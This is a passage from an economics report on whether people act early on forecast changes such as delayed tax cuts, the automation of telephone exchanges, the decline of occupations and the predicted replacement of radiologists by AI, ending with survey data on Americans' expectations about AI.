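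In House and Shapiro's model, households choose their hours of work N so that

v′(N) = u′(C) × W × (1 − τ)

In a model with rational expectations, households work up to the point where the burden of working a little more equals what the extra after-tax pay is worth to them. Households that foresee later tax cuts feel richer and spend more at once, so an extra dollar is worth less to them. Their hourly take-home pay has hardly changed yet, so they work less.

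In the model, employment falls by about 0.4 percent, or roughly 488,000 jobs, as soon as the law passes if households expect the cuts to expire in 2011, as the law provided. If they expect the cuts to last, it falls by about 0.8 percent. A second law, in May 2003, made the remaining cuts take effect immediately. Employment in the model then jumps to about 1 percent above its normal level.

The real economy also picked up in mid-2003. GDP rose 1.5 percent relative to its trend between the first and last quarters of the year, compared with 0.8 or 0.9 percent in the model. House and Shapiro conclude that ending the delay in the tax cuts explains about half of the rebound.

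This is weaker evidence than the German survey, because House and Shapiro assumed that households had foresight instead of measuring what workers expected. Hours of work recovered later than the model predicted, and much else was happening, including the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The result also depends on how easily people can shift their work from one year to another. House and Shapiro assume that a temporary 1 percent rise in take-home pay makes people work 1 percent more, which is a stronger response than many labour economists find. If the response is half as strong, employment in the model falls by only about 0.1 percent, and if it is a tenth as strong, employment does not fall.

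### From the signing of a tax law to its start

Mertens and Ravn (2012), in *Empirical Evidence on the Aggregate Effects of Anticipated and Unanticipated US Tax Policy Shocks*, looked for the same pattern across American tax changes since the Second World War. They used Christina and David Romer's history of tax laws, keeping only the changes that the Romers judged unrelated to the state of the economy at the time. Mertens and Ravn dated the news of each change to the day the president signed the law. They counted a change as anticipated if it took effect more than 90 days later, and as a surprise otherwise. By this rule, the cuts that the 2001 law scheduled for 2004 and 2006 were anticipated.

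"Empirical Evidence on the Aggregate Effects of Anticipated and Unanticipated US Tax Policy Shocks" reports that output, investment and hours of work fall between the signing of a tax cut and its start, while wages rise. All four rise once the cut takes effect. The early rise in wages suggests that people were offering less work. If businesses had become pessimistic and stopped hiring, wages would more likely have fallen.

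The date a tax bill is signed is an imperfect guide to when people learned about it. Newspapers usually cover a bill for months, so some people will have acted before the president signed it. But many wait until a law is certain. A month before Congress passed the 1964 tax cut, 40 percent of Americans did not expect it to become law.

Mertens and Ravn found no significant change in consumer spending before a tax cut began. In House and Shapiro's model, the 2001 law raises consumption by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent at first, so this finding is weak evidence against foresight. But researchers studying larger and simpler changes in income have also found that consumers wait until the change happens to adjust their spending.

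### Consumers who wait for the money

Poterba (1988), in *Are Consumers Forward Looking*, tested whether consumers responded to news of tax changes by examining monthly spending around the month when Congress passed each of five American tax laws between 1964 and 1986. Spending rose when Congress raised taxes in 1968 and fell when it approved income tax cuts of 25 percent over three years in 1981. In 1975 and 1986, spending moved in the expected direction, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

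Households spent more when a one-off tax rebate of up to $200 reached them in the spring of 1975, at least a month after Congress had approved it. Poterba estimates that each dollar of the rebate raised spending by 12 to 24 cents as the cheques arrived. He also cites David Wilcox's research on US Social Security pensions, which the government increased many times between 1965 and 1985. Pensioners had at least six weeks' notice, but retail sales rose only when the larger payments began.

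Poterba called his results on announcements tentative. Monthly spending on everyday goods varies so much that he could easily have missed a true rise of 1 percent. Many people probably also changed their expectations gradually while Congress debated the tax changes.

*Tax Policy and Consumer Spending* (Watanabe, Watanabe and Watanabe, 1999) examines 43 changes in Japanese taxes and social security contributions between 1975 and 1998. It dates the news of each change to the day the ruling party's tax committee sent its plan to the government, because the plan set out the details and parliament rarely altered them. It estimates that more than 80 percent of consumers responded when a change took effect rather than when they could have learned about it.

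Many of these consumers must still have considered how long a tax change would last, because they responded less to temporary changes than to permanent ones. Watanabe and colleagues calculate that consumers lost less than 0.1 percent of their consumption by ignoring the announcements. Like the prosperous Alaskans with their dividend, they had little to gain from planning ahead.

Japan's government announced the consumption tax rise of April 1997 30 months in advance. In theory, consumers who expected to be poorer should have trimmed their spending in 1994, but spending fell sharply when the tax went up, partly because shoppers had stocked up before the deadline. People seem to be much better at timing a purchase around a known date than at adjusting their everyday spending to a future change in income, and models of an AI transition rely mostly on the second ability.

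### Conditions for an early response

German shoppers knew when VAT would rise. Parliament passed the law in May 2006, and readiness to buy kept rising as January 2007 approached. Nobody can tell workers when AI will be able to do their jobs, and forecasts for AI in general differ by decades. A company's announcement that it will replace a call centre with AI next June would be closer to the German case, but it would give notice to only a few people.

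The news was also easy to understand. Bachmann and colleagues use criteria from the economist Valerie Ramey, who said that changes in sales taxes are easy to notice, understand and act on. Advances in AI are easy to notice, but it is much harder for a household to work out what they mean for it, since AI could raise a clerk's wage for years before lowering it, as in Korinek and Suh's example. In this respect, a forecast about AI is more like the central bank's announcement about interest rates, which professional forecasters acted on and households did not.

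Buying a fridge three months early also costs only a few euros in interest, and the household would still have had a fridge if the government had cancelled the tax rise. A little extra saving is similarly easy to undo. Retraining, however, can cost a year or more of pay, and much of that is wasted if the forecast is wrong. Even workers who expect AI to change their occupation may therefore have good reason to save first and retrain later.

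Shops also gain when customers hurry, and several large German retailers advertised discounts around the tax rise. D'Acunto and colleagues had only examples of these adverts, so their effect is unknown. News coverage of taxes jumped in November 2005, May 2006 and January 2007, but readiness to buy climbed steadily through 2006, so news cannot explain the whole response. Colleges and investment companies have similar reasons to sell courses and funds to people worried about AI, but they cannot give a deadline, and their customers may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

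A tax on AI or robots could meet all of these conditions. If a government announced one a year ahead, companies would have a strong reason to buy before it started. They would also have a reason to wait if they knew when it would end. The optimal robot tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' analysis drops to zero after about three decades, so some companies would probably delay automating in its last years.

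## Telephone operators and other occupations forecast to shrink

A telephone company that replaced its operators with machines had to set the date well in advance, much as a government does when it raises a tax. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by plugging one customer's line into another's at a switchboard. Mechanical switches let callers dial numbers themselves. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network through regional companies, converted its exchanges one at a time, and each changeover took only a few minutes.

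Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that automated their telephone exchanges at different times. They studied both existing operators (incumbents) and young women just starting work (entrants). In 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators. Many stayed only briefly, so roughly 14 percent of those born around 1900 held the job at some point.

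### Who knew the date

AT&T's engineers recommended mechanical switching for large cities in 1917, and company records from that decade include a projection that it would cut the number of operators there by up to 80 percent. The company's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

Each exchange then took two to three years to prepare. The company had to get regulators' approval, install the equipment, hand out dial telephones and print new directories. Customers needed to know when to start dialling, so local newspapers nearly always reported the changeover. A Salt Lake City newspaper article, *New Phones Prepared For Operation by Dial*, reported company officials as saying that automatic service was about a year away, due in August 1940. Its readers had about as much warning as German shoppers had of the VAT rise.

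But an operator who knew the date could not tell from it whether she would lose her job, because long-distance and emergency calls still needed operators. *The Telephone Girls*, a New Zealand newspaper report from March 1925, describes an exchange with about 150 women a few days before its changeover. They were still waiting for an official statement about their future. Many were temporary staff, and people generally expected most of the temporary staff to lose their jobs.

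Operators in cities without a date knew much less. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. An operator in Lowell who read about Lawrence and quit would have given up her job 14 years early. National forecasts were no better. Congress was told at a hearing in 1940 that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but AT&T did not convert its last exchange until June 1978, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) recount in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

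The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because people were making many more calls. Anyone who judged the occupation by its recent growth would have thought it a safe choice.

### How the company prepared

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that converting an exchange removed about two-thirds of its operators' jobs. It published staff numbers for one exchange that converted between the 1926 and 1927 counts.

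| Year | Telephones with a dial | Experienced operators | Operators in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 0% | 214 | 74 |
| 1926 | 0% | 244 | 35 |
| 1927 | 98% | 186 | 1 |
| 1928 | 98% | 157 | 0 |
| 1929 | 98% | 123 | 6 |
| 1930 | 98% | 120 | 4 |

The exchange halved its intake of trainees before the changeover and then almost stopped training. It also had 30 more experienced operators in 1926 than in 1925. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that companies temporarily needed extra operators to keep the service running while they prepared for the changeover.

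The company could rely on resignations to reduce its staff. As many as 40 percent of the operators at an exchange often resigned in a year. At that rate, if nobody replaced them, 100 operators would become 60 after one year and 36 after two. An exchange that needed only a third of its staff could therefore reach that number in little more than two years without dismissing anyone. In the table, the total fell by 33 percent between 1926 and 1927 and by less than 20 percent in each later year, so resignations alone could have accounted for the decline.

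This plan is difficult because the exchange needs all 100 operators until the last night. A company has to keep filling jobs that it knows will soon end, and temporary staff suit those jobs. While New Zealand's Post Office waited for equipment from overseas, it planned transfers for the operators it would displace.

The company foresaw more than its workers, mainly because it was making the decisions, including whom to keep, though workers could read the date of a changeover in the newspaper. The company also forecast the scale of the job losses well. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a changeover, though they studied smaller cities than the ones AT&T's engineers had in mind.

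### The operators ten years later

Tracing the operators was difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. They followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They also followed women of similar age and background who lived in the same neighbourhoods and had other jobs, and measured the effect of a changeover as

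(operators − neighbours in cities that changed over) − (operators − neighbours in other cities)

Comparing operators with their neighbours removes anything that affected all working women in a city, such as a local slump.

A changeover made an operator about 8 percentage points less likely to be an operator ten years later, a drop of about a third from the normal rate. For operators over 25, the drop was 12 to 14 points, and they were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for younger women, partly because many would have left work anyway.

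Operators who were still working after a changeover were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than those of operators elsewhere. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Few found another job in the telephone industry or at a private switchboard, such as a hotel's. Some moved to another city, which was unusual for women at a time when few had long careers.

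Many incumbents stayed, however. Among women over 25, operators in cities without a changeover were about 40 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be operators a decade later. After a changeover, the gap was still more than 25 points. Across the industry, the share of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69 percent in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940. The company mostly kept experienced women for the more difficult calls and stopped hiring school leavers.

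Because the census is taken only every ten years, the study cannot show whether operators started looking for other work before the changeover. A 1933 report by Ethel Best of the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarise, gives some idea. Best surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs elsewhere, including 10 in shops and 8 in offices, and 27 had neither. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less. Women who had lined up work during the year or more that the date was public should have had few such gaps. But the sample is small, and the Depression made jobs hard to find even for people who had prepared well.

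### The young women who came next

To study the next generation, Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that changed over before 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. The share of young, white, American-born women who worked as operators fell by about 0.7 percentage points after a changeover, but the share with any job did not change. Given the margin of error, a fall in overall employment as large as the fall in operator jobs is unlikely but not impossible.

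The young women found other work. Among those with jobs, the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 percentage points and the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 percentage points. Women aged 21 to 25 often got office jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work. Those aged 16 to 20 were more likely to become waitresses, and their average occupational pay fell by about 2 percent.

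Lower wages do not seem to explain why there were enough jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, although their data could have missed a change of up to 10 percent. They also found no sign that young women pushed other groups out of these occupations. Dial service did not make the local economy much more productive either. Telephone charges usually went up, and a business saved less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

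Feigenbaum and Gross favour the explanation that employers found new uses for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in that city. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of a doctor who hires a stenographer to take notes. They suggest that employers knew the changeover was coming and could plan for it, which may be why wages did not dip first. That would be foresight by local businesses, but the researchers had no data on employers' plans to test this.

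The result depended on the local economy. In cities that suffered most in the first years of the Great Depression, employment among young women did fall after a changeover. It also held up less well in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men.

Young women could have adjusted in this way without looking ahead. The number of young operators was growing before changeovers and dropped as soon as they happened, so entrants do not seem to have avoided switchboard work in advance. Once those jobs had gone, young women took whatever other work was available. They did not stay in school longer, possibly because the new office jobs required much the same education as the old ones.

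### Occupations that shrank in Sweden

Occupations usually shrink over decades rather than overnight. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied this gradual decline among Swedish workers, using earnings records from 1986 to 2013. They measured decline with data from the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly publishes employment figures and forecasts for each occupation. They classed an occupation as declining if its American employment fell by more than a quarter between the mid-1980s and the mid-2010s.

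Workers might have chosen or avoided an occupation knowing that it would shrink, so Edin and colleagues used forecasts from the 1980s to separate the declines that forecasters expected from those they missed. A typist or printer had little chance of foreseeing a decline that professionals with national data had missed. They also accounted for differences in workers' cognitive and other skills, since people with weaker prospects may have started out in weaker occupations.

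Workers in declining occupations earned at most 2 to 5 percent less over the 28 years than similar workers in other occupations. They worked fewer years, spent more time unemployed or retraining, and earned less when employed. The lowest-paid workers within each occupation lost as much as 8 to 11 percent of their earnings.

The average loss is surprisingly small for people whose occupations were disappearing. A shrinking occupation can lose many of its workers through retirement and ordinary job changes, so most of them are never laid off. Sweden also spends more than most countries on retraining, so American workers might have lost more. These estimates concentrate on declines that forecasters missed, so they are close to the loss from an unexpected decline and don't measure how much better a worker would have done with a good forecast.

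### Do entrants avoid shrinking occupations?

The spread of industrial robots can be used to test whether people entering the labour market respond by getting more education. *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2023) compares American local labour markets that adopted robots at different rates between 1993 and 2007. For every additional robot, four more people enrolled in college, mostly at community colleges, which offer cheap two-year courses near home. Graduates also shifted towards applied subjects such as computer science and engineering.

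Di Giacomo and Lerch explain this mainly by the lower cost of studying, though a modeller might take it as evidence that students foresaw and prepared for an economy with fewer factory jobs. If a school leaver can earn 30,000 dollars a year in a factory, two years of college cost her 60,000 dollars in lost pay, on top of the fees. If robots cut her chance of getting the factory job to a half and she would otherwise earn nothing, the expected loss of pay falls to 30,000 dollars. This gives her a reason to enrol even if she expects the job market to be the same in ten years.

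In the robot-tax model of Guerreiro and colleagues, young people choose a career based on 40 years of future wages. Real entrants could produce much the same shift by looking only at this year's vacancies. The two groups would choose differently before the robots arrived, when factories were still hiring but had poor prospects. Di Giacomo and Lerch measured the response to robots that companies had already installed, so their study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

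*Human capital investment and perceived automation risks* (Innocenti and Golin, 2022) uses a survey of workers in 16 countries. Those who feared that automation would affect their jobs were more likely to say they intended to train outside their workplace. The link might arise because some people tend both to worry and to plan, and people can say they intend to train without doing so.

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) ran a more convincing test in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*. They asked German workers how much of their occupation machines could do, then told a randomly chosen group what researchers had estimated. Workers had underestimated the figure on average, and those in the most automatable occupations had underestimated it most. The information made people more worried about their careers and raised willingness to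 train by about 5 percentage points among those in highly automatable occupations.

This experiment isolates one step between hearing news and acting on it. Many of these workers must have heard about automation but had not applied it to their own jobs, much like the British women who knew that the pension age was rising but not what theirs would be. A simple correction changed what a small minority of the workers were willing to do. It is harder to know whether they went on to take a course, because saying in a survey that they were willing took no time or money.

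### Is it short-sighted to stay?

Entrants in these cases adjusted fairly easily, while many incumbents stayed and bore most of the losses. This could have happened whether incumbents recognised the decline too late or fully anticipated it.

Suppose an operator earns 100 a year, her exchange will change over in two years, and the best job she can find elsewhere pays 94. If she leaves today, she gives up 12 in pay and any chance that the company will keep her on. If she leaves a month before the changeover, she gives up only 0.5 in pay. Her best plan is to stay for nearly all of the two years and look for another job towards the end. An economist who checked a year after the announcement would find her still in her old job and might conclude that she had ignored the news.

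Staying makes even more sense when a worker's skills are useful in only one job. If the operator's best alternative pays 70, her switchboard experience is worth 30 a year until the changeover and nothing afterwards, so leaving two years early costs her 60. Most Swedish workers given notice similarly kept working and did not actively look for another job for some time after the letter came.

Retraining is a separate decision that depends heavily on age. A course that costs half a year's pay and raises later earnings by 5 percent of the old pay takes ten years to pay for itself. A woman of 25 who expects to work until she is 60 would gain from it, but a colleague of 55 who also plans to stop at 60 would lose money. In the 1920s, many women expected to stop working when they married, which would have made the course less attractive at any age. Young people who have not yet trained for anything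 lose no skills by choosing a different occupation, so entrants can respond more than incumbents who have the same forecast.

The Swedish results put a rough limit on what the average worker could have gained by acting early. A loss of 2 to 5 percent of earnings over 28 years is worth about 7 to 17 months' pay. If retraining in 1986 had cost a worker a year's pay and prevented the whole loss, she would have ended up between five months' pay worse off and five months' pay better off. Staying in their occupation was a reasonable choice for most people, particularly since they could not be sure it would decline.

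That argument fails for the lowest-paid workers. They lost the equivalent of 27 to 37 months' pay, so a year's retraining would have been worthwhile even if it had prevented only half of the loss. But they were probably the least able to live without pay for a year. A liquidity constraint could explain their failure to retrain early as easily as a poor forecast could, and the earnings records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

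The best evidence of short-sightedness therefore comes from workers' beliefs. German workers in the most automatable jobs underestimated their exposure to automation the most, although they had the most reason to learn about it. Some of the displaced operators in Best's survey may also have done too little in the last months before the changeover, when they had almost nothing to lose by looking for another job.

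A model like Guerreiro and colleagues', in which entrants choose freely and incumbents stay where they are, gets the outcome roughly right in these cases but can mislead about timing. Women starting work in 1930 could see that operator jobs were no longer open and become typists or waitresses within months, so they lost little by not looking ahead. Feigenbaum and Gross expected most modern automation to arrive more slowly than the dial telephone did, which would give future workers more time to choose their education. But AI may arrive faster than that, and some occupations take ten years or more to enter. People who train for those occupations have to rely on a forecast, because they spend their twenties preparing before they can see what has happened to the jobs.

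## Radiologists after the 2016 forecast that AI would replace them

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In the United States, they need four years of medical school and at least five years of hospital training, so someone who started medical school in 2016 could not qualify before 2025.

At a machine learning conference in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he thought it completely obvious that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists in five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself.

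In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

Gans separates Hinton's forecast that AI would learn to read scans, a subject on which he was an expert, from his advice that hospitals stop training radiologists. Whether that advice was sound also depended on what else radiologists do, what regulators allow and how many scans doctors order, and Hinton had no special knowledge of those.

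### Medical students' reactions

*Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2018 survey of students at all 17 Canadian medical schools. Of the 322 who replied, 29 percent agreed that AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, and 68 percent that it would reduce demand for them. One in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had ruled it out.

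One in six was only about a dozen people in that survey, but Reeder and Lee (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*, found almost the same share among 463 American students. Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology* reports that 21.4 percent would have ranked radiology first if they had ignored AI, and 17.7 percent did so after considering it.

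Students interested in radiology were probably more likely to answer. About 1,230 graduates of American MD programmes applied to train in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues. That is only about 6 percent of a graduating class.

In the Canadian survey, students who had spent time around radiologists or felt they understood AI well were less anxious. They may have had better reasons to doubt the forecast, or they may have already decided they wanted the job.

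### Applications and training places

Interest in radiology reached its low point before Hinton made his forecast. *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor* (Shi, 2015) reported the fewest applicants in 15 years and unfilled places at 55 of 166 programmes. The table shows the number of applicants for the main type of training place in diagnostic radiology, which starts a year after medical school. The 2018 and 2019 figures are less reliable than the others because users of a student forum copied them from the national results (*2019 Match Data*, 2019). The 2023 and 2026 figures come from RT Medical (2026) and AuntMinnie (2026).

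| Year | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,141 | 999 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 1,603 | 944 | 1.7 |
| 2019 | 1,520 | 965 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 2,014 | 1,006 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 1,741 | 1,083 | 1.6 |

The recovery started before the forecast, so the forecast did not cause it. *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (AuntMinnie, 2018) reports that the fill rate for places that start straight after medical school rose from 88 percent in 2014 to 93 percent in the spring of 2016, months before Hinton's talk, and to 100 percent in 2018. But the forecast may have slowed the recovery. If AI put off one in six potential applicants in 2018, about 1,900 people would otherwise have applied, instead of 1,603.

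Hospitals expanded radiology training despite Hinton's advice. The APDR, an association of American radiology programme directors, counted 1,099 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2018 and 1,230 in 2025. Applicants filled nearly all of them, so when one student chose another specialty, someone else took the place. The surveyed students' worries therefore probably affected who became a radiologist more than how many did.

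Radiology had 15.5 percent fewer applicants in 2026 than at its 2023 peak, according to early APDR figures, while applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2 percent. The 2023 group had applied in the autumn of 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. RT Medical cites Francis Deng, a radiologist who follows these figures, as saying that uncertainty about AI may be part of the reason, but that interest in radiology has always gone up and down. A new system that asks applicants to mark their preferred programmes may also have discouraged people who wanted radiology only as a fallback.

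A more recent survey suggests that AI has a modest influence on most students' choice of specialty. Of 401 Canadian medical students and trainee doctors, 2.5 percent called it extremely influential and 57 percent said it had a slight or moderate influence, according to RT Medical.

### Pay, jobs and waiting times

Radiologists who ignored the forecast have done well. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, puts the average income of American radiologists in 2025 at $520,000, the second highest of any medical specialty and over 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade, so the real gain was closer to 10 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives a figure of $571,000.

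Mousa also reports record vacancy rates. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400. But AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of practising radiologists nationally grew by only 12 percent between 2010 and 2022.

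Patients have been waiting longer as a result. A study of 2.9 million scans covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, found that the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation rose 27 percent from 2023 to 2024, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026).

### What AI does in radiology

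Hinton was arguably right about image analysis in a narrow sense. By 2017, the AI model CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa explains that most radiology models detect a single finding in one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply their training data.

Newer tools also measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue, flag findings that a doctor might miss and, in some cases, write a preliminary interpretation, according to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026). About half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

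Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that AI detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every alert. Hospitals are buying AI to cope with the shortage of radiologists rather than to replace them, according to a market report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

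### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study in three hospitals, where staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and doing similar tasks.

If AI halved the time radiologists spend reading scans and their other tasks took as long as before, the same work would take 82 percent of the time, so each radiologist could handle 22 percent more patients. If AI did all the reading, each could handle 56 percent more. The gain would be far larger for the many radiologists who now work remotely and do little except read scans.

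Demand for scans can grow enough to absorb large gains in productivity. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 percent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans, which combine X-rays into detailed cross-sections. Nobody lost their job. Results came back sooner, so doctors ordered more scans, and scans per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Some of that growth came from faster scanners.

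Regulation also favours keeping a doctor involved. The US Food and Drug Administration approves software that assists a radiologist if it performs as well as similar products. Developers of software that works alone must also prove that it will reject any scan it cannot handle, such as a blurry one. Developers need new approval each time they retrain a model.

Malpractice insurers are another obstacle to replacing radiologists. A fault in widely used software could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, far more than a careless doctor would. Many contracts therefore cover only diagnoses that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and hospitals cannot afford to let software sign reports without that cover.

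### The cost of acting on a wrong date

Models with perfect foresight leave out the losses from acting on a wrong forecast. If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and taken no new trainees from 2017, the country would now lack five classes of about 1,100 radiologists each. That is roughly one in seven of the 39,439 radiologists in a study of job changes between 2013 and 2022, reported by Imaging Technology News (2026). If hospitals then started taking trainees again, the first new radiologists would be ready five years later.

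Individual students also lost something by acting too early. Suppose a radiologist earns 100 a year and a doctor in the student's second-choice specialty earns 80. If AI replaces radiologists as soon as she qualifies, she has to take other work that pays 40. If she thinks the chance of this is p, she can expect to earn more in radiology when

100(1 − p) + 40p > 80

A student who cared only about average pay should have chosen radiology if she thought the chance p that Hinton was right was below one third, for example 30 percent. If AI replaced radiologists ten years into a 30-year career, she would earn 60 a year on average, and radiology would be the better choice whenever p was below one half. A student who dislikes risk would choose radiology only if p were lower still.

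### Reasonable doubt about a forecast

Students in 2016 had good reasons to doubt Hinton's forecast. Software had been checking mammograms since the late 1990s. Controlled trials had gone well, and by 2010 radiologists were using the software on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer.

Gans and his co-authors later examined Hinton's statement in their book *Prediction Machines*. They looked at what radiologists do and identified five roles that people would keep for some time, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine. They did not claim that radiologists would necessarily fill those roles.

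Doubt like this makes it harder to conclude that people failed to prepare. Economists who study how workers respond to a forecast of decline usually choose occupations that did shrink, such as telephone operators, so the people who stayed look shortsighted. If one in four confident forecasts of an occupation's end came true on time, and workers sensibly ignored such unreliable forecasts, a researcher who studied only the occupations that shrank would find that every worker had ignored a correct warning.

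A good outcome does not prove that the doubt was rational. Some students may never have heard the forecast, and others may have looked only at how easily radiologists were finding jobs. The Canadian survey is better evidence because it recorded students' beliefs before anyone knew how the forecast would turn out. Almost half of those who ranked radiology first said that AI made them anxious about it. Unlike the British women who did not know their pension age, these students had heard the news, taken it seriously and chosen radiology anyway.

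One wrong forecast is compatible with rational expectations, which requires only that errors cancel out over many forecasts. Modellers who instead assume perfect foresight leave out false alarms, which give people a good reason to hesitate.

### The forecast may still come true

The five years that Hinton first gave ended in 2021, and his outer limit of ten has also passed. Gans compares radiology to a canary in a coal mine and takes some comfort from its survival, since radiologists seemed more exposed than most workers. But radiologists could still lose their jobs to AI in the 2030s. The profession's survival so far is evidence only about the AI it has faced, which has mostly been software that looks for one problem at a time.

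Some hospital leaders think regulation is the main thing protecting radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". Critics answer that patients would bear the risk. The AI developer Harrison.ai is supporting a company that is hiring radiologists to read scans remotely, according to The Imaging Wire's *Top Stories*. Harrison.ai evidently expects to need radiologists for a while.

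Fairly small changes could turn the shortage into a surplus. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* projects about 21 percent more radiologists by 2055 if training places stay the same, and 17 to 25 percent more scans, depending on the type of scan. If AI halved reading time, as in the example above, current radiologists could handle about that many extra scans, and hospitals would have little need for the additional radiologists.

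Students who start medical school now will qualify in about 2035. The recent fall in applicants may mean that some are overreacting, as others did in 2018, or that they are responding sensibly to much better AI.

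## How households, workers and students are responding to expected AI

The students who worried about radiology in 2018 were reacting to a forecast about one profession. Forecasts about AI now cover most office work, and almost everyone with a job or a course to choose has heard some of them. Researchers know a good deal about what people expect from AI, somewhat less about what they intend to do, and least about what they have done.

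### Forecasts by 10,980 American adults

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult, as part of their work on economic scenarios. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The table gives the answers for four of the tasks.

| Task | AI already can | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
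| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Build and maintain a working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

The median adult expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. The median adult also thought AI would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and that a worker who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation.

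Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through their economic model. The median result for 2030 was GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and 4.2 percent fewer people in cognitive occupations than in mid-2026. Respondents did not forecast these figures themselves. They answered five questions, and the model supplied the rest, including how quickly companies build new capital and how slowly wages adjust, so someone could give the same answers and still expect a recession.

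Only 3,259 people gave usable answers to all five questions for 2030. Korinek and colleagues asked some of the others about 2027 instead, and excluded anyone who was unsure. The GDP figure therefore describes people who have a view on AI, and those without one may be the least prepared.

Opinions varied widely even among people with a view. A quarter of them gave answers implying a GDP gain of 3 percent or less, and another quarter gave answers implying 19 percent or more. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task that suits it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

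People also seem to expect more change in other people's jobs than in their own. Workers in cognitive occupations typically said that by 2030 AI would be able to handle tasks that fill 27 percent of their own working hours. Their answers about the eight listed tasks implied that it could handle 71 percent of cognitive work in general. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because workers know about parts of their jobs that no list of tasks includes, and eight tasks give only a rough estimate for all cognitive work. But cognitive workers cannot all be less exposed to AI than the average cognitive worker. The German workers in Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner's experiment similarly underestimated how much of their own occupation machines could do.

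### How much saving these forecasts would justify

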